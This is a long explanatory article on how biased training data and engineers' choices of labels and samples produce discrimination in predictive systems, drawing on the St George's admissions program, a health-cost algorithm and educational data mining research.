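# How biased training data and engineers' choices produce discrimination in AI systems

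## What training data bias is and where engineers' decisions enter

Training data is biased when the past examples engineers use to build a predictive system lead it to treat some groups of people worse than others. Some examples may be wrong, a group may be missing, or the data may accurately record a world that was already unequal. Engineers also decide what to predict, which information to use and how to test the result, so it is often hard to say whether the data or the engineers' decisions made a system discriminatory.

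An early case occurred at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1980s the school had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places, according to *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). It interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to about 70% of those, so the first reading of the forms largely decided who got in. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the readers, thought a computer could do this work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues graded applicants and wrote a program to mimic them, hoping mainly to save time but also to end inconsistencies between assessors. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the human panel, and their results matched 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

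The application form had no question about race, but the program used surname and place of birth to classify applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. Some staff noticed rules of this kind in an internal review, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions and would have only marginal effects. In December 1986 two senior lecturers went to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's law against race discrimination. The Commission found that up to 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or origin. The school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to the government's answer to Parliament in Hansard's *St Georges Medical School* (1988).

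Most systems today do automatically what Franglen did by hand. Engineers give a learning procedure past examples, called training data, and the procedure produces a model, which is a rule that turns information about a new person into a prediction. Each example has features, the information the model takes as input, such as a student's attendance. It also has a label, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, such as "graduated". At St George's, the old application forms supplied the features and the panel's grades were the labels. Surname served as a proxy, a feature or label that stands in for something else, in this case race. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes the program as learning from earlier admission files, but Lowry and Macpherson, writing at the time, report that a member of staff wrote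 and modified it himself.

Lowry and Macpherson held that the program only reflected existing bias and added none. *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem* (2016), a post in the AI Incident Database, reproduces a newspaper interview in which a spokesperson for the Commission took the same view. The evidence supports them only in part. If the program and the panel agreed on 90 to 95% of applications, they differed on 100 to 200 out of 2,000, which is more than the 60 people who may have lost an interview. The agreement rate therefore cannot show that the program penalised women and minorities just as much as the panel had. Franglen also made decisions that the data did not require. He chose to reproduce the panel's grades, had the program infer race from a form that did not state it, and measured success by agreement with the panel, so a program that copied the panel's prejudice would score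 higher than one that did not.

The panel's grades appear to have been a poor guide to merit. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that about 37% of non-Caucasians got into the school through clearing, the late round that fills empty places after exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasians. Many applicants whom the screening had passed over turned out to have the necessary exam grades. Admitting them through clearing also kept the student body looking mixed, which Younge thinks is why the school did not notice the problem.

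### Statistical bias and societal bias

"Biased data" can mean two things, which *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash, Barocas and colleagues, 2018) separates. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world, which arises when the sample does not resemble the population the model will be used on or when the measurements are wrong. Societal bias is injustice in the world that the data accurately describe. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives the example of redlining, racial discrimination in housing that shaped where Americans live. Even a correct record of where people live today contains societal bias. If the record also had more gaps for one group than for another, it would contain statistical bias too.

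A school's records can contain both societal and statistical bias. If students from poor families drop out more often because they have to earn money, an accurate list of dropouts contains societal bias. If teachers are more likely to report late students from one ethnic group, the lateness records contain statistical bias.

The same record can also fall under either heading, depending on what the engineer takes it to mean. The St George's grades accurately recorded the panel's decisions. But if an engineer treats them as a measure of who would make a good doctor, the fault is one of measurement, because the grades were too low for women and minorities.

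Collecting more data can correct a shortage of examples, but not unfair labels. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates this with an invented scenario. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job applicants from their CVs, using people's ratings of earlier candidates as labels, and it rates women low. He adds many more women to the data, but the model doesn't improve because the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones.

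### What counts as algorithmic bias, and as harm

In an influential 1996 analysis, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called computer systems biased if they "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Baker and Hawn (2021) quote that definition in *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, but use a narrower one for their review of research on schools and universities. They define algorithmic bias as a model performing substantially better or worse for one group than for another.

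Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition requires a moral judgement that the treatment is unfair. An auditor can apply Baker and Hawn's definition using just a table of predictions and outcomes, but the result is only as reliable as the recorded outcomes. The St George's program might have matched the panel's own grades equally well for every group, and so passed Baker and Hawn's test, but it is plainly biased under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition. Conversely, a dropout model that is less accurate for rural students is biased under Baker and Hawn's definition, even if nobody agrees that the students suffered an injustice.

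Baker and Hawn also use "algorithmic" mostly for models that an automated procedure derived from data. That would exclude St George's, though they add that many of the same problems occur in hand-made systems, such as the formulas behind Britain's disputed 2020 school exam grades. Below, algorithmic bias means that a model makes systematically worse predictions for one group or systematically treats it worse, which covers both definitions.

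A biased system can harm people by denying them something or by portraying them badly. An applicant who was denied an interview at St George's suffered allocative harm, the loss of an opportunity or resource. Representational harm is the stereotyping or demeaning of a group, or its absence where it ought to appear. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that searches for first names common among Black Americans more often brought up advertisements containing the word "criminal". Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their work, that the harm would be allocative if such advertisements led lenders to turn down Black applicants. Even if no lender saw the advertisements, the stereotype would still do representational harm. Allocative harm gets most of the attention, partly because researchers can measure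 it.

### Six sources of harm

The 2019 version of Suresh and Guttag's framework divides the ways in which a model can come to harm people into six, and Baker and Hawn supply a school or college example for each:

- Historical bias: accurate data carry an existing inequality into the model. A model of student grades becomes more accurate by predicting five points less for everyone in a certain group, once an engineer has included group membership as a feature.
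- Representation bias: the training data contain too few, or untypical, members of a group. One model of college graduation worked poorly for Indigenous students, who made up a very small part of the sample that its builders used.
- Measurement bias: features or labels are less accurate for one group than for another. A school documents and punishes violence by students of one race and overlooks the same behaviour in others, and an engineer then uses the school's records as the label for "violent".
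- Aggregation bias: engineers fit one model to groups that differ. Detectors of students' emotions that researchers built from urban, rural and suburban students together worked worse for all three than detectors built for each group alone.
- Evaluation bias: the students in the test data do not resemble those on whom a school will use the model. Many papers on educational prediction do not even report which populations the researchers tested.
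- Deployment bias: people put the model to a use that its builders did not intend. A school takes a detector of disengagement, meant to help teachers support students, and uses it to assign participation marks.

The version published in 2021 adds a seventh source, learning bias, which covers choices in the training procedure that widen the gap between groups. For instance, a procedure that minimises errors over all students reduces them most by getting the largest group right.

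In most of these cases, a property of the data does harm only in combination with someone's decision. The school's discipline records were slanted before any engineer saw them, but they entered the model because an engineer accepted them as a measure of violence. Engineers also decide how to use data on group membership. Baker and Hawn cite a survey of educational data mining, the field that builds such models. Among the papers that included demographic information, about half used it as a feature for making predictions but not in testing the model, where it could have shown whether the model worked equally well for everyone.

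Of the six, deployment bias depends almost entirely on decisions, since it can occur even with sound data and a sound model. Representation bias can persist even when engineers make good decisions. Suresh and Guttag note that if a group makes up 5% of the population, a perfectly drawn sample will still contain few of its members, and the model will tend to be less reliable for them. A college with a handful of Indigenous students each year cannot collect thousands of their records, though it can still decide whether to rely on the model's predictions for them. In an entry on algorithmic bias for the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, Abeba Birhane objects for similar reasons to the slogan "bias in, bias out", which implies that data is the only cause.

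### Two kinds of wrong prediction

Suppose that a college runs a model on 100 new students, and then waits to see who graduates.

| | Model predicts success | Model predicts failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student graduates | 72 | 8 (wrongly predicted to fail) | 80 |
| Student leaves without a degree | 5 (wrongly predicted to succeed) | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The model is right about 87 students. It wrongly predicts failure for 8 of the 80 who graduate, or 10%, and wrongly predicts success for 5 of the 20 who leave, or 25%. Which mistake does more harm depends on how the college uses the prediction. If the college uses it to decide admissions, the 8 are turned away even though they would have graduated. If the college uses it to assign tutoring, the 5 miss out on help they needed, and the 8 get tutoring they didn't need.

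Researchers usually call these errors false positives and false negatives, but which name applies depends on the outcome a study counts as "positive". In a loan example from Suresh and Guttag, a deserving applicant whom the lender turns down is a false negative. A student who would have graduated but is flagged as a likely dropout is also wrongly predicted to fail, but is called a false positive because the system counts dropping out as the positive outcome.

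Overall accuracy can conceal a difference between groups. For another 100 students, also including 80 graduates, the model might again be right 87 times but wrongly predict that 12 will fail and only 1 will succeed. If used for admissions, it would reject 50% more capable students from this group than from the first, at the same accuracy. Fairness criteria are rules about which of these figures should match across groups, and different criteria require different figures to match.

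### Three claims about cause and effect

Arguments about discriminatory AI tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The most common claim is that the data cause the discrimination. The St George's case fits this claim to the extent that the panel's grades already penalised women and minorities. To establish the claim more generally, a researcher would have to change the data while keeping the engineers' choices the same.

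Others hold that engineers' own views are the cause. Franglen's case cannot settle that, because he was one of the assessors whose judgements he copied. A proper test would have programmers with different views work from the same data. It would also have to distinguish their views from their decisions. An engineer who defines a "successful student" by grade point average, because the college has that number on file, may disadvantage students who succeed in other ways without holding any opinion about them.

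The remaining claim is that such systems perpetuate inequality once in use. At St George's the program applied its deductions to every form for years, and IEEE Spectrum reports that many staff regarded it as beyond question. But its decisions have to be compared with those people would have made without it. The Commission's spokesperson saw no reason to think that selectors at other schools discriminated less. About 12% of St George's students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, although Lowry and Macpherson caution that such percentages mean little without knowing who applied. The program's written rules also gave the Commission concrete evidence of discrimination that it would have struggled to get from a panel's private judgements.

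## Choosing the outcome to predict and checking how it was recorded

Engineers usually start with a loose aim, such as finding the patients who need help or the applicants who would do well. Databases don't record need or promise directly, so engineers train the model to predict a recorded outcome that seems close enough. At St George's, the vice-dean used the panel's grades as that outcome.

The choice of label can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Given enough data, most learning algorithms approach the average value of the label among people with the same features. A better algorithm gets closer to that average, so if the label understates one group's needs, it reproduces that error more closely.

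### Cost as a stand-in for illness

In the best-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that American health systems used to pick patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

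The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health and costs. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

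Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer cut-off by swapping healthier white patients above it for sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

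The cause was the label the algorithm was trained to predict, which was how much a patient would cost in the coming year. It predicted cost well for both races. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and childcare, and to patients' dealings with doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, in which those with Black doctors took up more preventive care. Cost was therefore a faulty measure of illness, even if the figures recorded spending accurately.

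There were understandable reasons to predict cost. The programmes aim partly to save money, sicker people cost more on average, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that care management works mainly by preventing sudden crises and raises some other kinds of spending, so emergency and hospital costs, or illness itself, would match its purpose better. They compared these options by training three models on the same patients, with the same features and procedure, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

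| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% incurred | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The cost model here is the researchers' own, so its 14.1% differs from the commercial product's 17.7%. The Black share of the top group nearly doubled from one label to another. An engineer who compared the models on accuracy alone might have thought the choice of label unimportant, because each model was reasonably good at finding patients who were costly or ill.

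Doctors' judgement did little to make up for the label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had enrolled those with the most predicted illnesses in each band.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with a label that combined cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. New York's financial and health departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019, the day after the study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial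 bias claims*. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that the departments told UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study.

### When outcomes exist only for selected people

The hospital had cost and health data for every patient. In many settings, outcome data exist only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. Researchers call this problem selective labels. A college, for example, has graduation data only for the students it admitted. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail and lending as examples. A detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

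Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, proved that under certain conditions a model trained on prejudiced selectors' records favours the group they were prejudiced against. The data must contain outcomes only for the people selected, and must record those outcomes correctly. The selectors must judge everyone's chances accurately but hold one group to a different standard, which economists call taste-based discrimination. They must also know something relevant that never enters the data, such as how an applicant came across at interview.

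For college admissions, the selectors' rule would look like this:

- admit an applicant from group A if the chance of success is at least *c*;
- admit an applicant from group B if the chance of success is at least *c* + *τ*.

Here *c* is the ordinary standard and *τ* (tau) is the size of the prejudice. The selectors work out each chance from both the recorded features and their unrecorded impressions. An engineer then trains a model on the admitted students. For applicants from one group with the same recorded features, the model's prediction equals

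average success of all such applicants + average extra success, due to unrecorded qualities, of those who got in.

When *τ* is larger, applicants from group B need stronger unrecorded qualities to get in. Those admitted therefore beat how well such applicants would do on average by a wider margin, though the average itself stays the same. The engineer's data contain their good results but not their interviews, so the model predicts more success for everyone in group B. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

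For example, suppose groups A and B each have 300 applicants, whose application forms are identical apart from the group. In each group, 100 applicants have a 0.4 chance of graduating, 100 have a 0.6 chance and 100 have a 0.8 chance. The selectors can learn an applicant's chance only from the interview. They admit A applicants whose chance is at least 0.6, but B applicants only if their chance is 0.8. They therefore admit 200 from A, of whom 140 graduate, and 100 from B, of whom 80 graduate. An engineer can turn these records into a label in at least three ways.

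| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation, using admitted students only | 140 of 200 = 70% | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Admission, using all applicants | 200 of 300 = 67% | 100 of 300 = 33% |
| Graduation, counting rejected applicants as failures | 140 of 300 = 47% | 80 of 300 = 27% |
| True rate if the college admitted everyone | 180 of 300 = 60% | 180 of 300 = 60% |

A model trained on the same prejudiced records favours group B if the engineer has it predict graduation among admitted students, but harms group B if the engineer has it predict admission or counts rejected applicants as failures. Rambachan and Roth prove that the harm grows with the prejudice in both of the latter cases. Engineers make both choices in practice. Companies that automate hiring commonly use past hiring decisions as the label, and some medical models treat untested patients as not having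 the disease.

The model's predictions are still wrong when the bias is reversed. Fair selectors would have admitted applicants from both groups at 0.6 or above, and the model would have predicted 70% for each group. Prejudice raised the prediction for B to 80%, further from the true 60%. A college that relied on the model would rank every B applicant above every A applicant, though the groups are equally able. If it then admitted all of group B, the results would be worse than the model predicted.

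The figures also hold only if the model can distinguish the groups. If nothing in the data revealed the group, the model would predict 73% for everyone when trained on graduation among the admitted, and 50% when trained on admission. If an applicant's school or postcode fully revealed the group, the model would again predict the separate figures, even though the engineer had left the group out of the inputs. Rambachan and Roth show that when the features only partly reveal the group, more prejudice can move the gap between the groups' average predictions in either direction.

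Without knowing how rejected applicants would have done, an engineer can only put limits on the true graduation rate. For group A, it lies between 47%, if all of them would have failed, and 80%, if all would have graduated. For group B, it lies between 27% and 93%. Counting the rejected as failures gives the bottom of each range, and the more people the selectors rejected, the more this can understate the group's rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers the general problem of evaluating a model when the selectors had unrecorded information, and for certain measures of error it also gives a range. To get a single figure, it has to assume that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and that people of every recorded type had some chance of selection. The first assumption fails when selectors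 act on interviews.

### How far bias reversal holds in practice

Rambachan and Roth illustrated their result with New York City's records of police stops from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. Unlike a biased admissions panel, which admits fewer people from the group it disfavors, biased officers search more people from the group they distrust, including many who arouse little suspicion. Those searches turn up less, so the group looks safer in the data.

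The researchers used police stops in which officers searched someone, and excluded the officer's stated reason for the stop from the model's inputs. They then selectively deleted search results to simulate increasingly biased police forces. As the bias grew, fewer African Americans appeared in the riskier half when the model predicted whether a search had found contraband. More appeared there when the model predicted the search itself, or when the researchers counted unsearched people as carrying no contraband. The simulation confirms that the mechanism works on real features and outcomes, but it can't show how often real officers or admissions panels behave that way, because the researchers built in the kind of prejudice that their theory assumes.

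Evidence from hiring gives little reason to expect reversal. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) studied CV screening at a Fortune 500 firm. Standard models picked interviewees whom the firm was more likely to hire, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the firm's existing practice did. This result is compatible with Rambachan and Roth, because hiring is a human decision and the label may carry the firm's preferences. Li, Raymond and Bergman also built a model that gave extra credit to applicants with high potential but uncertain prospects, which improved both the hiring rate and diversity. Interviewing such applicants also supplies some of the outcomes missing from selective records.

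Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, found that both a sophisticated model and a simpler one discriminated against Black defendants in New York City bail cases, although the training data excluded race. Defendants come before judges more or less at random, so every judge sees a similar mix. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, so the researchers could compare judges to estimate how defendants would have behaved if everyone had been released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the same idea to correct the models, which removed the measured discrimination and made the predictions more accurate.

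These findings are compatible with the theorem, because it only compares a model trained on more prejudiced records with one trained on less prejudiced records. Both models could still be unfair. A group can gain from bias reversal and still fare worse overall, for instance because the features describe its members less well.

The theorem covers only selectors who judge people's chances correctly, with or without random error, and then apply a harsher standard to one group. Selectors who misjudge a group because of a stereotype, or who find its members harder to assess, might produce different patterns in the data. The proofs also assume an ideal model with unlimited data. In practice, a strongly prejudiced panel may admit so few people from group B that the model's estimate for them is mostly noise.

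### Adding prejudice to a label on purpose

A recent admissions experiment tests more directly whether biased data cause discrimination, because it changed the data and kept the engineers' choices the same. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then added points to men's scores and took points from women's, varying the average change, *b*, from 0 to 2.5. They trained models on the altered scores.

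The models had no feature for gender. Their inputs were embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produced to summarise each applicant's CV, essays, references and transcripts. As *b* grew, the share of women among the top-ranked 20% fell, reaching effectively zero at *b* = 2.5. The average original score of the chosen class also fell, because the models replaced women with men who had lower original scores.

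To measure the bias, the researchers used language models to rewrite each application so that the same person appeared once as a man and once as a woman, and compared the two predictions. They also proved a formula for the gap:

bias of the model = bias it would have with the original scores + 2*b* × (how much the rewriting changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man).

The change in probability was 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. The model's bias with the original scores was −0.64 points, which slightly favoured women. At *b* = 2.5 the formula therefore gives −0.64 + 5 × 0.91, or about 3.9 points in favour of the male version of the same applicant. The measured bias followed the formula closely.

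The formula also shows why leaving gender out did not help. Prejudice in the labels affects the predictions to the extent that the remaining features reveal a person's group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) likewise found, across several standard datasets, that biased labels did the most damage where other features were strong proxies for the group. In two datasets with weak proxies, even the highest level of label bias tested made no significant difference to the fairness measure.

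Removing proxies for gender is difficult. After Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender from the applications, a model shown a randomly chosen man and woman could still pick out the man 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They got better results by asking admissions staff to help list 396 relevant things, such as particular coursework and work experience, and having a language model score every application on them. Models that used only these scores could barely identify gender, showed almost no bias between the male and female versions of an application, and chose the strongest classes. But when the researchers simulated evaluators who favoured graduates in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men, the quality of the chosen class fell as the favouritism grew, because degree subject was a legitimate item on the list and the model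 learned to give it too much weight.

The −0.64 arose before the researchers had added any prejudice. They suggest that the embeddings missed some qualities that the officers valued and that were more common among women, so the model used signs of gender instead. The same thing may have happened at Amazon, whose experimental hiring tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Most accounts blame biased hiring records, but Isley and colleagues point out that missing features could have produced the same penalty, so a biased model does not prove that its labels were biased.

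### When people record the outcome unevenly

Isley and colleagues knew exactly how much bias the scores contained because they had added it themselves. In ordinary records, such as a school's discipline files, the amount of bias is unknown, and bias can enter through whoever observes, reports or judges the outcome.

Students themselves can introduce bias when the label comes from their answers to a questionnaire, such as one about motivation or understanding. Baker and Hawn warn that these answers may vary with confidence, with how a culture interprets the question, or with stereotype threat, the worry about confirming a low opinion of one's group. Two students who understand a lesson equally well may then get different labels.

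Engineers often hire people to label recordings or texts, a job known as annotation or coding. Baker and Hawn cite a 2018 study by Okur and colleagues in which American coders systematically misread the emotions of Turkish students from their facial expressions. A common safeguard is to have two coders label each video, but this might not expose the errors, because two American coders could make the same mistake. To find such errors, coders who share the students' background would have to judge some of the same videos. Professional training does not remove the problem either. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide to auditing medical algorithms, gives the example of radiologists who grade arthritis from knee X-rays and miss causes of pain that affect underserved patients. A model trained on the radiologists' grades would learn to miss the same causes.

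Engineers control annotation, so they can recruit different coders, rewrite the instructions or have a sample labelled again. But when the labels come from a school's records of misbehaviour, engineers can't go back and observe which students really misbehaved. In a 2023 chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee argue that better algorithms and fairness measures can't by themselves repair labels distorted by prejudice, and that the best course may be to predict a different outcome that prejudice affects less.

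A second example shows why the usual tests fail. Suppose a school has two groups of 1,000 students, and 100 students in each group misbehave during the year. Staff watch one group closely and record 90 of its offenders, but they record only 45 in the other group.

| | Closely watched group | Less watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Students who misbehaved | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Students with a record of misconduct | 90 (9%) | 45 (4.5%) |
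| Offenders with no record | 10 | 55 |

If its features reveal the group, a model trained on these records will predict a risk of 9% for the closely watched group and 4.5% for the other. Suppose an auditor then checks the model's calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate within each group. If the auditor takes the observed rates from the same records, they will match the predictions exactly, and the model will pass even though it makes one group look twice as dangerous as the other.

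A correct model would fail the same test. If it predicted 10% for both groups, it would seem to overstate the risk slightly in the closely watched group and by more than double in the other. Even a model that identified all 200 real offenders and nobody else would appear, when checked against the records, to accuse 10 innocent students in the closely watched group and 55 in the other. A careful auditor might conclude that the model was biased against the less watched group and ask the engineers to fix it.

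Recording outcomes less accurately for one group can also cancel bias reversal. In the admissions example, the model rated group B higher because 80 of its 100 admitted students succeeded, against 70% in group A. Staff are unlikely to misrecord who graduated. But suppose the label were a tutor's rating of "good progress", and tutors overlooked the progress of 10 of those 80 students. The two groups would then look equal, and if tutors overlooked any more, group B would fall below group A. The model would then rate group B lower because of the tutors' harsher marking, even though its students had faced a higher bar for admission. Rambachan and Roth assume that this does not happen, but acknowledge that mismeasured outcomes are a serious concern in many real settings.

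### How to check a label

The *Playbook* recommends beginning with the decision the model will inform. An auditor asks the people who use the score what they do with it, writes down what an ideal model would predict for that purpose, and only then looks up what the actual model predicts. The two can be surprisingly different, as some of the *Playbook*'s medical examples show.

| Purpose | What the model should predict | What it predicts | Why groups may differ |
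|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whom emergency staff see first | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient is likely to use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Scheduling clinic appointments | Choosing not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients cannot get there |
| Offering preventive care | A new illness | A diagnosis code on an insurance bill | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital and the insurance |

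A school that predicts truancy from absences has the same problem as the clinic, because the register may not show whether a student was skipping lessons or caring for a relative.

The auditor next compares the score with the best available measure of the ideal outcome, sorting people into bands by score and plotting each group's average on that measure for each band. If the groups' lines are separate, people with the same score differ, on average, in what the model was supposed to measure. This comparison revealed the gap of 4.8 illnesses against 3.8. The same chart with cost on the vertical axis would have looked reassuring because the algorithm, in the *Playbook*'s words, "predicted a biased target very well".

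No measure of the ideal outcome is perfect. Doctors can diagnose an illness or check blood pressure only in patients who come in, so even these measures miss people who have trouble getting care. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore advise repeating the comparison with several measures that have different flaws. In a school, an auditor could compare discipline records with anonymous surveys and outside observers' notes. Surveys are flawed too, but students' reluctance to admit misconduct probably has different causes from a teacher's reluctance to report it.

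An auditor should also find out who has no label and what the engineers did about them. In the admissions example, the college has outcomes for two thirds of one group's applicants and one third of another's, so an auditor can learn little about the applicants as a whole by comparing graduation rates among those admitted. Filling in the missing outcomes with zeros is worse, and easy to miss because the finished dataset looks complete.

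*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy fairness criteria for every group and still predict the wrong quantity. It presents a newer kind of test, which checks whether a finished model predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts something it should not be tracking, such as group membership. A model of academic promise would fail if it predicted family income better than academic promise. The test needs a trustworthy record of the intended outcome, so it can't help an auditor who has only the school's slanted discipline files.

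If the label fails these checks, the *Playbook* first recommends retraining the model on a better label, ideally one of the measures that exposed the fault. This can take a lot of work. In one of its emergency-department projects, staff at a large academic hospital suspected that the standard triage score, which depends partly on the resources a patient is likely to use, was a poor guide to urgency. Emergency doctors and nurses listed conditions they would not want to miss, and data scientists translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the hospital's records. Measured against this new label, the existing score caught critical conditions much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients. If no available record comes close to the ideal outcome, Obermeyer and colleagues advise collecting new data, or suspending the algorithm until someone finds a solution.

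## Deciding whose records go into the training data

A model can predict badly for people whose records the engineers never collected, even when the label is sound. This representation bias often starts before anyone has thought about training a model.

### How a group goes missing

Most engineers train a model on the records they can get rather than a random sample of everyone the model will be used on. Statisticians call this convenience sampling. Engineers who gather web text for language models do the same.

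Baker and Hawn explain that some schools are much harder to study than others. Some urban districts restrict research on their students so heavily that collecting data there is slow and expensive, so rules meant to protect students also keep them out of the data. Remote rural schools are costly to visit. Some schools and universities are too poor or too bureaucratic to have good data systems, and some welcome researchers more than others. A model trained only on data from well-off suburban children may also work for poorer children in cities, but researchers have no grounds for expecting it to.

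Many educational models learn from software records of students' answers, errors and requests for hints. Students without a laptop or a reliable internet connection generate fewer of these records. Baker and Hawn cite Holstein and Doroudi's argument that this lowers the quality of learning technology for the students who already have the least access to it.

Even after collecting data on a group, engineers can underrepresent it by deleting incomplete records. They often do this because many learning procedures can't handle missing values. Suppose a district has 900 students who stayed at one school and 100 who changed schools, and test scores are missing for 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. Deleting the incomplete records leaves 810 students who stayed and 50 who moved, so the movers' share falls from 10% to under 6%. Those 50 may also be untypical of students who change schools,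 for instance because they came from well-organised schools that forwarded their files.

Deleting incomplete records can remove a large part of a study's sample. Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, tested models that detect students' emotions from their behaviour in mathematics software. In a small American city, 219 middle-school students described themselves in a survey, but the researchers dropped all but 95 because no observer had recorded the others' emotions in class. They then tested the models only on groups of at least ten, which excluded students who called themselves Caribbean or East Asian, among others. These totals don't show whether the deletions changed the mix of students, but an engineer can check by comparing each group's share before and after.

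That comparison requires a record of who the students are. *Who's Learning?*, a 2020 survey by Paquette and colleagues of five years of educational data mining publications, found that most reported at least one kind of demographic information. But the share reporting each category ranged from 5% to 59%, and only 15% of publications used the information in their analyses.

### Why few examples raise a group's error

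A model trained on few examples of a group can treat coincidences as patterns. If the training data include only ten students from a group, and two of them dropped out because of illness, the model may learn that whatever else those two had in common predicts dropping out. Among a thousand students, such coincidences mostly cancel out.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the data:

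group's error ≈ *σ*²/*m*^*p* + *τ*²/*n*^*q* + *δ*

Here *m* is the number of examples from the group and *n* is the total number of examples. The first term, *σ*² divided by *m* to the power *p*, covers what the model can learn only from the group's own examples. The second, *τ*² divided by *n* to the power *q*, covers what it can learn from anyone's. For example, an extra hour of study might raise grades equally in two groups whose average grades differ. Every student's record then helps the model estimate the effect of study, but only a group's own records help it estimate that group's average. The last term, *δ*, is a floor that remains however much data the engineers collect.

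If *σ* is 1 and *p* is one half, the group's own term is one over the square root of the group's size.

| Examples from the group | Group's own term |
|---|---|
| 44 | 0.15 |
| 440 | 0.05 |
| 4,400 | 0.015 |

Each tenfold increase in a group's records cuts the term by about two thirds. The first 396 extra records lower it by 0.10, but the next 3,960 lower it by only 0.03, so an extra record lowers the term far more for a small group than for a large one.

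Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five real datasets, and the results varied widely. In one, a model classified photographs of animals and vehicles by whether the thing pictured moves by air or by land. The value of *p* was close to one half, and only a group's own pictures made much difference. In another, a model predicted which students would earn a certificate in Harvard and MIT online courses. The value of *p* was 0.14 for students with at most a secondary education and 0.07 for the rest, so ten times as many records from a group would cut its own term by only about 28% for the first group and 15% for the second. Ten times as many records overall would cut the shared term by about three quarters.

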